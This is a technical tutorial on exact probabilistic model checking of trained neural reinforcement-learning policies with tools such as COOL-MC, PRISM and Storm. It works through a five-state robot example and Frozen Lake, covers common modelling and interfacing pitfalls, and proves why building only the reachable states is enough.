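# Exact model checking of Markov chains induced by trained neural policies

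## The policy, the environment model and the Markov chain they form

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system to compute how likely the system is to do a particular thing, such as reach a goal or crash. Engineers have used it on wireless protocols, aerospace designs and other systems that involve chance. In recent years researchers have also applied it to neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more. The trained network acts as a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. It might drive a taxi around a simulated city or decide which bridge to repair this year.

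This kind of training does not guarantee how the policy will behave. In *COOL-MC*, the paper that introduced the tool of the same name, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) point out that rewards generally cannot express complex safety requirements, and that it is hard to tell whether training has gone on long enough. A designer can penalize collisions, but the learner then trades collisions against progress, and the penalty does not enforce a bound such as "at most one run in a hundred ends in a collision".

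Training curves and accuracy, the measures people commonly look at instead, can mislead. A training curve plots the reward collected during training. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, tested agents separately at regular points during training and found that the curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the agent's real performance, partly because the agent is still exploring and changing while its scores are recorded. Accuracy is the share of states in which the network agrees with an expert. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses ice with holes in it. A network that matches the expert in every state but one can still play poorly if its action in that state leads into a hole. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, reports such a case from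 an experiment in which a language model wrote the weights of small policy networks. Editing one network to agree better with a set of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement it was supposed to meet.

Freezing the network, running it many times and counting the failures gives an estimate of how often it fails. A model checker can compute the failure probability instead, but it needs a finite model of the environment that lists the states and gives known probabilities for what each action does in each state, which is a demanding requirement. Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that guarantees from model checking hold with respect to the specified model and property. Whether they carry over to a real robot depends on how well the model matches the robot's surroundings.

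### Definitions

The environment model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, including an initial state s₀, and a finite set Act of actions. For a state s and an available action a, the transition function Tr gives a probability distribution over next states, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. Tr is a partial function, undefined for (s, a) when a is unavailable in s. Labels such as "goal" or "fall" mark the states of interest. An MDP can also have a reward function, which is used in training and in questions about expected total reward. The process is called "Markov" because the distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action.

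An MDP contains two kinds of uncertainty. The outcome of an action is random, with known probabilities. The choice of action is open, or "nondeterministic", and the model assigns it no probability. An MDP alone therefore can't determine how likely a fall is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that one cannot define a probability space on an MDP, and *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a standard tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, likewise allows probabilities only after every choice is settled.

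A policy chooses the action in each state. A *memoryless deterministic policy* is a function π from S to Act that gives each state s one available action π(s). A *memoryless stochastic policy* gives each state a distribution over available actions, such as "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3, and draws a new action from it each time the system visits that state. "Memoryless" means that the choice depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

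A trained network fits the definition. It typically receives a vector of numbers and returns one number per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest number; this is an argmax policy. The vector is an observation O(s) computed from the state s, so the chosen action is π(O(s)). When the observation consists only of the state's own variables, O can be omitted from the notation, as it is below. Because the definition doesn't refer to layers or neurons, Gross, Jansen and their co-authors could use the trained policy unchanged, whatever its architecture, which many other methods of verifying neural networks cannot do.

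A *Markov chain* is a model with no choices left: each state s has a single distribution over next states, and P(s, s′) denotes the probability of moving from s to s′. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it as an MDP with exactly one action per state, which is a handy way to think of what comes next. Fixing a deterministic policy strikes out every action except the chosen one, and the result is the *induced chain*:

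P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′)

To fill in the transition matrix's row for state s, one runs the network on s and copies the distribution that the MDP gives for the chosen action. The network determines only which distribution is copied, and all the probabilities come from the environment model. If the policy is stochastic, the row is instead a weighted mixture of these distributions. A policy with memory requires extra states.

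A path in such a chain is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. Any single infinite path usually has probability zero, so we start with finite beginnings of paths, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of their steps. Forejt and his co-authors assign that same probability to the set of all infinite paths that share a given beginning, called a cylinder. To find the probability of an event such as "the robot falls at some point", we group the paths that contain a fall by their beginning up to the first fall. The groups do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to the probability of the event. When the event is entering a given set of states at any time, this sum is called a reachability probability.

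### A robot with five states

In a simple example, a robot has to reach a goal and can take a short route past a ledge or a long detour. Its environment is an MDP with five states, small enough to solve by hand.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | short | 3 with 0.8, 1 with 0.2 |
| 0 (start) | long | 2 with 1 |
| 1 (ledge) | back | 0 with 0.5, 4 with 0.5 |
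| 1 (ledge) | jump | 3 with 0.3, 4 with 0.7 |
| 2 (detour) | go | 3 with 0.9, 2 with 0.1 |
| 3 (goal) | none | final |
| 4 (fall) | none | final |

Suppose the trained network's highest output is "short" in state 0 and "back" in state 1. State 2 offers only "go". Copying the rows for these actions gives the induced chain below. Each final state gets a self-loop with probability 1, because every state of a Markov chain needs a distribution over next states.

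| From | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot starts in state 0 and never enters state 2 under this policy, since only the action "long" leads there. The chain's row for state 2 therefore does not affect the answer.

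How likely is a fall? The shortest way to fall is 0, 1, 4: the robot slips onto the ledge and then falls while trying to get back. Its probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The robot may also get back to the start, try the short route again, slip again and fall this time. That is the path 0, 1, 0, 1, 4, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01. Each further round trip between start and ledge multiplies the probability by another 0.1, so

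0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9,

or about 0.111. The same reasoning for the goal gives 0.8 + 0.08 + 0.008 + … = 8/9. The two figures add up to 1, which leaves probability 0 for the path on which the robot shuttles between start and ledge for ever. That path exists in the chain, but its first n round trips have probability 0.1 to the power n, and this shrinks to nothing as n grows.

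Nobody lists paths like this for a chain of realistic size. A model checker reaches the same number by solving equations between the states.

### Checking the policy, checking the whole MDP, and sampling

The figure 1/9 is for one policy, whereas in classical probabilistic model checking, Kwiatkowska and Parker define the verification of an MDP as checking that a property holds under every possible policy. The model checker does this by computing the smallest and largest probabilities that any policy can produce. For a plain reachability probability, policies without memory or random choices already reach both extremes, so for the robot it is enough to try the four combinations of an action in state 0 with an action in state 1. Taking "long" leads to a fall with probability 0, whichever action the policy has for the ledge. "Short" with "back" gives 1/9, and "short" with "jump" gives 0.2 ×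 0.7 = 0.14. The best value is therefore 0 and the worst is 0.14.

Suppose the robot's probability of falling must be at most 0.12. The MDP violates this requirement because a policy that jumps from the ledge falls with probability 0.14, but the trained policy satisfies it. If the bound is 0.1, the trained policy violates it too, even though another policy never falls. Every policy meets a requirement that its MDP meets, but a given policy may or may not meet one that the MDP violates, so someone who intends to deploy this network needs to check the policy itself.

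The best value is still useful as a yardstick. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a bridge-maintenance study that shares its main title with the tool paper, trained a policy to maintain three bridges on a common budget and computed a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over a 20-year horizon. The minimum over all policies was 0%. Taken by itself, 3.5% could mean either a careless policy or an unforgiving environment, and the comparison shows that the policy is at fault. (The deterioration rates in that model are invented, as Gross says, so neither figure describes real bridges.)

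When a model is small enough for a model checker to find the best policy, there is little reason to train a network and check it afterwards, and the robot would do well to use the model checker's policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) gives the usual reason for training one on larger MDPs. The number of states grows so fast with the number of variables that computing an optimal policy becomes infeasible, whereas the chain induced by a trained policy contains only the states that the policy reaches and keeps one action in each. However, when the whole MDP is too large to solve, the best achievable value is usually unknown, so an analyst who finds a 3.5% failure probability cannot say how much of it a better policy would have avoided.

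Sampling also concerns a single policy. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes its systematic form, statistical model checking, as simulating the model, testing each run against the property, and reporting an estimate with its likely error. If 111 of 1,000 runs of the robot end in a fall, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.13. Both 0.1 and 0.12 lie inside it, so the sample can't determine whether either requirement is met, although the exact value can. The default target in PyDSMC, a program for sampling neural agents, is an error of at most 5% of the estimated value at 95% confidence. By the same approximation, meeting that target for the robot takes roughly 12,300 runs, and the interval can still miss the true value about one time in twenty.

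Rare failures are harder to detect by simulation. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 runs will show no failure about nine times out of ten. A model checker avoids this problem in principle because it covers every reachable state, however unlikely a simulation is to visit it. Its results still have a small numerical error, which is distinct from sampling error.

Sampling requires much less than model checking. It does not have to store the chain, and it can work without a written model. Gros et al. built PyDSMC for environments that exist only as simulation code, as most reinforcement learning benchmarks do. Model checking cannot be used to compute the probability for these environments until somebody writes a model.

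### Where the method came from

Probabilistic model checkers are considerably older than the practice of applying them to neural networks. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) lists E-MC², MRMC, PRISM, the Modest toolset's model checker and several others besides Storm, which is about a decade old. Some of these, including PRISM and Storm, handle MDPs as well as Markov chains and can extract an optimal policy from an MDP. The choices left open in those MDPs typically represented a scheduler, an unknown component or a controller still to be designed.

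In the conference paper *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020, as cited in *UMB*, 2026), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues let a trained network choose the actions while a statistical model checker simulated the MDP. (Timo Gros, the first author, is a different person from Dennis Gross of COOL-MC.) They tried this on a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving task on a grid.

Two tools followed in 2022. MoGym, built on the Modest toolset, lets users train an agent on a formal model and then assess it by sampling. COOL-MC connects trained networks to Storm and computes the probability on the induced chain. At the time, Gross, Jansen and their co-authors knew of no mature tool that tightly integrated exact model checking with deep reinforcement learning. One obstacle they named was that the training environment and the formal model that a checker can read often differ in their states, actions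 or rewards. Gross and Spieker extended the approach in 2024 to policies that choose actions at random. Much of the published work on exact checking of neural policies comes from this line of research, with Dennis Gross as an author throughout.

A user of the method first writes the environment as an MDP, usually in the PRISM language, whose commands specify when an action is available and what it may lead to. The user also matches the model's variables and actions to the network's inputs and outputs. The tool then explores the model from the initial state, runs the network in each state it reaches to get an action, and stores only the states that this action can lead to. Networks that sample their actions or use information from earlier steps need a modified construction, as do several policies acting together. Once the chain is complete, the user states the property in PCTL, a logic for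 claims about probabilities, and the model checker computes the answer from the chain. The user then has to judge how precise that number is, and whether the model, which has to fit into memory, was detailed enough to justify that precision.

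## Writing the environment model and connecting the network to it

The robot's environment fits in a table of seven rows, but the taxi world that Gross, Jansen and their co-authors used has 8,576 states, too many to write out by hand. The PRISM language instead describes an MDP by variables and rules, and a program works out the states from them. The modeller must then connect the network to this description so that each input and output means what it did in training. Most mistakes at this stage produce no error message, and the checker still returns a precise probability, but for a different environment or policy than the intended one.

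### The robot in the PRISM language

Here is the complete model of the robot:

```
mdp

const double slip = 0.2;

module robot
  s : [0..4] init 0;

  [short] s=0  -> 1-slip : (s'=3) + slip : (s'=1);
  [long]  s=0  -> (s'=2);
  [back]  s=1  -> 0.5 : (s'=0) + 0.5 : (s'=4);
  [jump]  s=1  -> 0.3 : (s'=3) + 0.7 : (s'=4);
  [go]    s=2  -> 0.9 : (s'=3) + 0.1 : (s'=2);
  [end]   s>=3 -> true;
endmodule

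label "goal" = s=3;
label "fall" = s=4;

rewards "steps"
  s<3 : 1;
endrewards
```

The opening keyword gives the type of model. In an MDP, two commands that apply in the same state offer the policy a choice. If the keyword were `dtmc`, for a discrete-time Markov chain, PRISM would pick one of the two uniformly at random, according to its manual. The robot would then take "short" and "long" half the time each, and "back" and "jump" half the time each, so the computed probability of a fall would be about 0.062 regardless of what the trained policy does. According to an older page of the manual, PRISM gives a warning in this case because the cause is often a user's mistake.

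The next line defines a constant, the probability of slipping onto the ledge. A file may also leave a constant without a value, in which case the user supplies one when starting the check. This makes it easy to check the same model for a range of values.

Everything between `module` and `endmodule` describes the robot. The module has one variable, `s`, an integer from 0 to 4 that starts at 0. The language has little besides bounded integers and Booleans, so a modeller has to divide a speed or an angle into steps before it can go into an ordinary MDP.

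The six lines with arrows are the commands. Each begins with the name of an action in square brackets, followed by the guard, the condition under which the action is available. The outcomes follow the arrow, separated by plus signs, each with its probability. The prime in `s'=3` marks the value of `s` in the next state. In state 0, "short" therefore leads to state 3 with probability 0.8 and to state 1 with probability 0.2. The probabilities in a command must add up to 1, or PRISM reports an error. "Long" has a single outcome, so its probability can be left out.

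The command named "end" covers both final states. The word `true` after its arrow means that no variable changes, which gives states 3 and 4 their self-loops. Without this command, neither state would have an outgoing transition, so PRISM would add the loops itself and print a warning. The warning matters because PRISM also adds a loop when a command elsewhere has been forgotten. If the "go" command were missing, PRISM would add a loop to state 2, and a robot that took the detour would stay there forever. Its probability of falling would still be 0, but it would never reach the goal.

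The COOL-MC guide on GitHub gives a reason to leave out the "end" command for training. It advises against self-looping final states because the simulator used for training stops when the agent reaches a final state and never executes the transitions there.

The two labels name conditions on the variables, so a property can refer to "fall" instead of `s=4`. Guards and updates cannot use these labels. The last block is a reward structure that assigns 1 to every state that is not final, so the total reward over a run is the number of steps the robot takes. Putting an action's name in square brackets before the condition attaches the reward to that action instead. Models used for training should use this form, according to COOL-MC's guide.

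By default COOL-MC treats such numbers as penalties during training, and a reward structure that is correct PRISM code can still train the wrong behaviour. If the step count were the only penalty, an agent would learn to take the short route and jump from the ledge, because that policy ends the run soonest. It takes 1.2 steps on average, compared with 1.33 for "short" and "back" and 2.11 for the detour. It also has the highest probability of a fall, 0.14.

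Rewards on final states also need care. The short listing in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* gives a reward of 1 to the state in which the patient has survived, and that state loops to itself. A run that stays there collects the reward again at every step, so a total-reward calculation has to stop adding rewards when the run reaches that state.

Realistic models have several variables, and a command can then cover many states at once. For a vehicle on a 5 × 5 grid with a ten-unit tank, one might write

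```
[east] x<4 & fuel>0 -> (x'=x+1) & (fuel'=fuel-1);
```

This line alone describes the move east in 200 states (4 columns × 5 rows × 10 fuel levels). All the changes in an update happen at once and use the old values, so `(x'=1) & (y'=x)` sets `y` to the old value of `x`.

A model can also have several modules, for example one for the robot and one for a moving obstacle. Commands in different modules that share an action name execute together if both guards hold, and their probabilities multiply. If the names differ, only one module moves at a time, and in an MDP the policy has to choose which one. So if the obstacle has its own action names, the policy must also decide when the obstacle moves. PRISM accepts such a model, and it is legitimate in other kinds of analysis, but a robot's network has no output for that decision.

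Repeating an action name within a module causes a related problem. PRISM allows two commands with the same name to apply in the same state, and treats them as two choices. If the network outputs that name, its output doesn't determine which command is executed. A model used to check a policy should therefore offer each action name at most once in each state.

### A simulator for training and a model for checking

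Many networks are trained in a simulator before anyone writes a PRISM model. The simulator usually follows the interface of OpenAI Gym, a Python library since succeeded by Gymnasium, in which the environment is a program that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. COOL-MC can train a network in a Gym environment and check it against a PRISM model. Gross, Jansen and their co-authors state that the tool assumes no formal relation between the two. The user is responsible for making sure they describe the same environment.

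COOL-MC requires a PRISM model, but a separate simulator is optional. Without one, COOL-MC wraps the model as a Gym environment and steps through its commands without first building the whole MDP. Training and checking then use the same transition probabilities, which removes a large source of error. They still differ because the wrapper ends an episode after a maximum number of steps (100 by default) and can penalise the agent for choosing an unavailable action, while the check does neither.

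When the simulator and the model are separate programs, the following procedure will find most disagreements between them.

1. Write a function that translates each simulator state into values of the model's variables, and run it on states from recorded episodes. If two simulator states that behave differently get the same values, the model is missing a variable.
2. For each pair of a state and an action, place the simulator in the state, take the action many times, and list the states that follow. A successor to which the model gives probability 0 proves a disagreement the first time it turns up. In the other direction one needs repetition: an outcome with probability 0.1 fails to appear in 50 tries only about once in 200 such attempts.
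3. Compare how often each successor appeared with its probability in the model.
4. For the same pairs, compare the rewards, the available actions, and whether the episode ended.
5. Run the frozen policy in the simulator from the usual starting state and compare its success rate with the value from the model checker.

Some of the comparisons in step 3 will fail by chance. The small version of the Frozen Lake game has 11 squares on which the player can act and four moves on each, so there are 44 pairs of square and move. If the modeller tests one frequency per pair against a 95% interval, about two will fall outside even when the model is correct, so a single outlier is a reason to collect more samples before changing the model. The modeller should also test edge squares separately, because it is easy to write a command that handles walls incorrectly. In the top left corner, for example, a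 move to the left can slip up or down, and both "left" and "up" run into a wall, so the player stays put with probability 2/3.

Some simulators cannot start in a chosen state. Recorded episodes can supply the counts instead, but they contain few visits to unusual states, which often occur just before a failure. For those states, reading the simulator's code may work better.

The last comparison cannot replace the others, because it tests only the states this policy visits, and two errors may cancel out, for instance if the model makes slips too frequent but recovery too easy. It is useful for finding errors outside the single steps. If all single steps agree but the overall rates do not, the cause must be in the starting state, the way the network is connected, or a time limit.

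### What rounding and time limits do to Frozen Lake

Frozen Lake shows how much such details matter, because one can work out its best success probability exactly. Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* documentation gives the small map, with S for the start, F for ice, H for a hole and G for the goal:

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The player moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and to each side with probability 1/3. If a move would take the player off the grid, the player stays in place.

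The squares are numbered from 0 to 15, row by row. A careful player can always avoid the holes in the upper left part of the map. On square 4, below the start, for example, moving left means pushing against the wall, and slips go only up or down, never into the hole on the right. A player who moves this way reaches square 9 with probability 1, as does the policy that Gross, Jansen and their co-authors trained.

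From there on the player has to take risks. Let v₉ be the probability of reaching the goal from square 9, and so on. The best moves are down from 9, left from 10, left from 6, right from 13 and down from 14. A slip back into the upper left part costs time but no safety, so its value is again v₉. This gives

v₉ = (v₁₃ + v₉ + v₁₀) / 3

v₁₀ = (v₉ + v₆ + v₁₄) / 3

v₆ = (0 + v₉ + v₁₀) / 3

v₁₃ = (v₁₄ + v₉ + v₁₃) / 3

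v₁₄ = (v₁₄ + v₁₃ + 1) / 3

The solution is v₉ = 14/17, v₁₀ = 13/17, v₆ = 9/17, v₁₃ = 15/17 and v₁₄ = 16/17. With these values, no other move on any square gives a higher average, so the best success probability from the start is 14/17, about 0.8235. The 2022 policy matches this to the two decimals reported, with a probability of 0.18 of falling into the water (3/17 is about 0.1765) and 0.76 of reaching the goal from square 10 (13/17 is about 0.7647).

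In his study of networks written by a language model, Gross reports an optimum of 0.822. The PRISM model in that study rounds the probability of the intended direction from 1/3 to 0.33. If the remaining 0.67 splits evenly between the two sides, the same equations give 0.8222, which agrees with his figure. The rounding accounts for the whole discrepancy of about 0.0013.

A difference of 0.0013 would not matter in most applications, but Gross accepts a policy only if its probability lies within 0.0001 of the optimum. This test works in his study because he computes both probabilities on the same model. If he had taken the target of 14/17 from the original game, even an optimal policy would have missed it by more than ten times the tolerance.

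Simulation would be unlikely to reveal such an error. Narrowing a 95% confidence interval for the success rate to ±0.0013 takes about 340,000 episodes, and distinguishing 0.33 from 1/3 with the same confidence takes about 77,000 single moves. Comparing the constants in the two programs takes only a minute. The example command in COOL-MC's guide also sets this constant to 0.33, so anyone who copies it will use the rounded value too. PRISM accepts an expression such as `1/3` as the value of a constant in the model file, so the rounding is unnecessary.

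Time limits have a much larger effect. An episode of Frozen Lake ends when the player falls into a hole or reaches the goal, but Gymnasium also cuts it off after 100 steps on the small map. The PRISM model has no such limit, so the careful player can push against walls for as long as it takes. By calculation, the policy described above reaches the goal within 100 steps only about 74% of the time. Simulations will therefore show about that success rate while the model checker reports 82%, although neither program contains a mistake.

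This gap led Gym's own developers to set the threshold for solving the game too high, at an average reward of 0.78. Since the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, that means a success rate of 78%. *Revise the unattainable reward_threshold to an attainable value*, a change to Gym's code on GitHub, lowered the threshold because no policy can achieve that rate within 100 steps. EnvPool's *Toy Text* documentation, which describes a reimplementation of the game, lists 0.7.

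To put a time limit into a PRISM model, one adds a step counter. For the robot with a limit of four steps, the module gets a second variable, `t : [0..4] init 0;`, and the command for "short" becomes

```
[short] s=0 & t<4 -> 1-slip : (s'=3) & (t'=t+1) + slip : (s'=1) & (t'=t+1);
```

with corresponding changes to the others. The policy that takes "short" and "back" then falls with probability 0.11 instead of 1/9, because the limit cuts off the third trip to the ledge and everything after it. The price is size. Each state now exists in several copies, one for every count at which a run can reach it, so a limit of 100 steps can make a model about a hundred times larger. If the network does not read the clock, it is cheaper to put the step limit into the property and leave the model alone.

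### What the network reads

The code that turns the model's variables into an observation must produce the same features the network received in training, in the same order and on the same scale.

The order of the inputs is the easiest thing to get wrong. The taxi model in Gross's study has ten variables, and a network will still run without an error if two of them are swapped. The order of the outputs matters too. Gym numbers the moves of Frozen Lake as left, down, right, up. A tool that sorts action names alphabetically would order them as down, left, right, up, and a network connected in that order would move down whenever it selects left. On square 4, this would replace a safe move with one that slips into the hole with probability 1/3.

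Training programs often scale each input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and many keep updating these constants during training. The final constants are part of the policy, like the weights, and have to be saved and frozen with it. For example, suppose a robot's network takes z = s/4 as input instead of s, and its outputs on the ledge are 1 − z for "back" and z for "jump". In state 1, z is 0.25 and the robot goes back. If the checker passes on the raw value 1, the outputs are 0 and 1 and the robot jumps. The computed probability of a fall then rises from 0.111 to 0.14, although the network is unchanged.

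Some variables exist only to make the PRISM model work, such as the extra pixel in COOL-MC's version of the James Bond video game. COOL-MC has a setting that hides chosen variables from the network. The user has to hide the same variables during training and model checking.

Besides reordering and rescaling, the observation function can look up values that the model file doesn't contain. ICU-Sepsis is a benchmark that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Its states are numbered, and each number stands for a cluster of similar patient conditions. The PRISM version keeps only this number, but the policy takes 47 clinical features as input, including age, laboratory values and a score for organ failure. Whenever COOL-MC passes a state to the policy, it looks up the feature values at the centre of that state's cluster. Repeating the check therefore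 requires the table of these values as well as the model file.

COOL-MC also uses the same table there to label states. A guard or a label in that PRISM file can refer only to the state number, so a property about patients with severe organ failure has no suitable label to refer to. COOL-MC adds such labels from the features while it builds the model. For example, a state whose organ-failure score lies in the top quarter gets the label "high_sofa". The bridge-maintenance model is at the other extreme, because Gross lets the policy read the model's variables as they are.

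If two states produce the same observation, a policy that sees only the current observation must treat them alike. The chain still keeps them separate, because they may lead to different futures. This lets us test how a policy would cope with a poorer sensor. Gross, Jansen and their co-authors changed the input to their taxi network so that every fuel level from 6 to 10 appeared as 6, while the fuel in the model still fell one unit at a time. Model checking then gives the exact effect of the coarser gauge without retraining.

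When the fuel gauge reports only a range, COOL-MC permits every action that the network would choose for some fuel level in that range. More than one action may then be available in a state, so the result is an MDP rather than a Markov chain, and the checker computes a best and a worst value for it.

A short test catches most errors of this kind. It records a few thousand states during training or evaluation in the simulator, with the input vector and chosen action for each. It then translates the same states into the model's variables, runs them through the code that the checker uses, and compares both the vectors and the actions. Comparing only the actions is weaker, because an incorrect input vector often still produces the right action by chance.

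### One answer for each state

Copying one row of the MDP for each state works only if the network always chooses the same action in a given state. Suppose the robot's network takes "short" at the start but picks "back" or "jump" with equal probability on the ledge. The robot's true probability of falling is then 0.126. A checker that queries the network once per state would treat whichever action it drew on the ledge as the fixed choice and report either 0.111 or 0.14, with nothing in the output to indicate the error.

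Unintended randomness usually comes from code left over from training. Learning agents sometimes take random actions to explore, and this has to be switched off for the check. The network also has to be in evaluation mode. Otherwise dropout, which disables randomly chosen neurons during training, changes the outputs from one query to the next. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network, and in training mode it uses averages over all the inputs in a batch, so the action for a state could depend on which other states were processed with it. Networks that carry information from one step to the next, or read several recent frames, can also choose different actions in the same model state.

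If "back" and "jump" get exactly equal outputs, no single action has the highest output. Many libraries return whichever comes first in the list, so the order of the outputs determines whether the robot falls with probability 0.111 or 0.14. The deployed program has to break the tie in the same way. If it chooses between the tied actions at random instead, the policy is random in that state.

Near ties are more common than exact ties and can cause as much trouble. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and a graphics card may use a different order from an ordinary processor. When two outputs differ by one part in ten million, the checked network and the deployed one may therefore choose different actions even though their weights are identical. It helps to save the chosen action and the gap between the two highest outputs for every state in the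 chain. Where the gap is tiny, one can run the check with each of the two actions, and the near tie is harmless if the result barely changes. The people who deploy the network can also test it against the saved list, state by state.

### When the network picks an unavailable action

The robot's network still has an output for "short" when the robot is on the ledge, where only "back" and "jump" are available. An ordinary network can give that output the highest value.

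Gross describes what COOL-MC does in this case: it takes the first available action in the alphabetical order of the names. The policy under test is then the network combined with this rule. How much the rule matters depends on the network and the model. Suppose that the robot's network chooses "short" both at the start and on the ledge, and that on the ledge "jump" has the next highest output. Several reasonable rules would lead to the following results:

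| Rule for an unavailable action | On the ledge the robot | Probability of a fall | Probability of reaching the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First available by name (COOL-MC) | goes back | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| Available action with the highest output | jumps | 0.140 | 0.860 |
| Random available action, equal chances | does either | 0.126 | 0.874 |
| Ignore the command and stay | stays for ever | 0 | 0.800 |

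COOL-MC would certify this policy against a requirement that the probability of a fall be at most 0.12. But if the robot's software takes the best available action, as many programs do, the deployed robot violates the requirement. Staying put gives the lowest probability of a fall in the table, but it leaves the robot waiting on the ledge forever in one run out of five, because the same state always produces the same useless command.

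Because of the alphabetical rule, renaming an action can change the result even when the environment and the network are unchanged. Renaming "back" to "return" in the PRISM file makes "jump" the first name in the list and raises the reported probability of a fall from 0.111 to 0.14.

Whoever deploys the network therefore has to implement the same rule, with the same action names, or check the policy again under the rule the deployed software uses. It also makes sense to list the reachable states in which the trained network chooses an unavailable action, to see how often the rule applies. In Gross's study, the feedback given to the language model after a failed check begins with such a list. If the list is empty, the rule never applies to this policy in this model, and all the rows of such a table are identical.

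One can also avoid the rule altogether by making every action available in every state, as Gross assumes in the sepsis and bridge models. COOL-MC's guide recommends this for the sake of training, because an agent that picks an unavailable action otherwise receives a penalty. For the check, the gain is that the model itself now contains the consequence of a pointless command. If the real robot ignores "short" while it stands on the ledge, the modeller adds

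```
[short] s=1 -> true;
```

and the policy that keeps choosing it gets the result in the last row of the table.

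## Building only the states the policy can reach

COOL-MC runs the network while it explores the model, and stores only the states that the network's choices lead to. Building the whole MDP and then deleting every action that the network does not choose would also work well for the robot, but a larger MDP may not fit into memory.

### The algorithm

```
build_chain(s0):
    number = {s0: 0}        # every state found so far, with its number
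    queue  = [s0]           # states found but not yet expanded
    rows   = []
    while queue is not empty:
        s = remove the first state from queue
        a = choose(s)
        row = {}            # entries start at 0
        for each outcome (p, t) of action a in state s with p > 0:
            if t is not in number:
                number[t] = size of number
                append t to queue
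            row[number[t]] += p
        append row to rows
        store the labels and rewards of s
    return number, rows
```

The function `choose` stands for the whole policy under test. It computes the observation, runs the network, and applies the rule for unavailable actions. The robot's network has no output for "end", but "end" is the only action available in the two final states, so the rule selects it there.

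Here is the run for the robot, whose network chooses "short" at the start and "back" on the ledge:

| State taken from the queue | Action | Outcomes | New states | Queue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | short | 3 with 0.8, 1 with 0.2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 3 (goal) | end | 3 with 1 | none | 1 |
| 1 (ledge) | back | 0 with 0.5, 4 with 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (fall) | end | 4 with 1 | none | empty |

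The program has built 4 of the 5 states and 6 of the 11 transitions. It never reached state 2, the detour. Of the five missing transitions, one belongs to "long", two to "jump" and two to "go".

The finished chain numbers its states in the order they were discovered, so the goal is now number 1 and the ledge is number 2. Someone who looks up "state 2" in the result gets the ledge's value and may mistake it for the detour's. Stormpy, Storm's Python interface, can optionally store the variable values with each state, which prevents this mix-up.

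The line that adds `p` to the row matters when two outcomes lead to the same state. In the top left corner of Frozen Lake, for example, two of the three outcomes of "left" leave the player in place. Overwriting the entry would store 1/3 instead of 2/3, and the row would no longer add up to 1.

How the program identifies repeated states also matters. Volk and colleagues warn that two Python state objects that compare as equal must represent the same state, so the comparison has to cover everything that distinguishes states. If the taxi model's comparison left out the fuel level, the program would treat a taxi with a full tank and one with an empty tank on the same square as a single state.

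The loop always ends when the model is finite, because each state enters the queue at most once. PRISM's bounded variables guarantee that the model is finite. A model written directly in Python may contain a counter that grows forever, and then the queue never empties.

In his 2026 study of how a blood bank orders platelets, Gross describes COOL-MC's construction as a recursive, depth-first search, which follows one successor as far as possible before turning to the next. The queue above searches breadth-first. Both methods find the same states and transitions and differ only in how they number the states. An explicit queue is safer in Python, which by default stops a recursion after about a thousand nested calls.

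### Why the built part is enough

Let R denote the set of built states. Unlike the built chain, the full induced chain also has rows for the states outside R. For the robot, the full chain has five states and eight transitions.

R contains the initial state. For each state s in R, the loop took s from the queue and added every state that the chosen action can lead to, so R also contains every state the chain can enter from s in one step. By induction, a path from the initial state never leaves R. Every state in R is also reachable, since the loop added each one, other than the initial state, through a step of positive probability from a state already in R.

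The program copied each row of R completely, so each step has the same probability in both chains, and so does each finite beginning of a path. These beginnings determine the probability of every event, so the probability of a fall is also 1/9 in the built chain.

PCTL needs slightly more, because its formulas can be nested. Take the requirement that the robot must have at most a 0.25 probability of ever entering a state from which a fall is at least 50% likely. The outer probability refers to paths from the start, but the inner one refers to paths from each state along the way. We therefore show that a formula has the same truth value in both chains at *every* state of R, by induction on how the formula is built:

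- A label such as "fall" has the same truth value because the program copied the labels.
- "Not" and "and" combine truth values that already agree.
- A probability formula at a state s of R compares a bound with the probability of the paths from s that satisfy some condition. These paths stay in R. The simpler formulas in the condition have the same truth values there, so the same paths satisfy the condition, with the same total probability.

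The argument also holds when the number of steps is limited. Expected total rewards are also the same in both chains, provided the program copies the rewards. In the example, a robot on the ledge falls with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9 = 5/9. The robot enters the ledge with probability 0.2 and can reach the fall state only through it, so the requirement holds in both chains.

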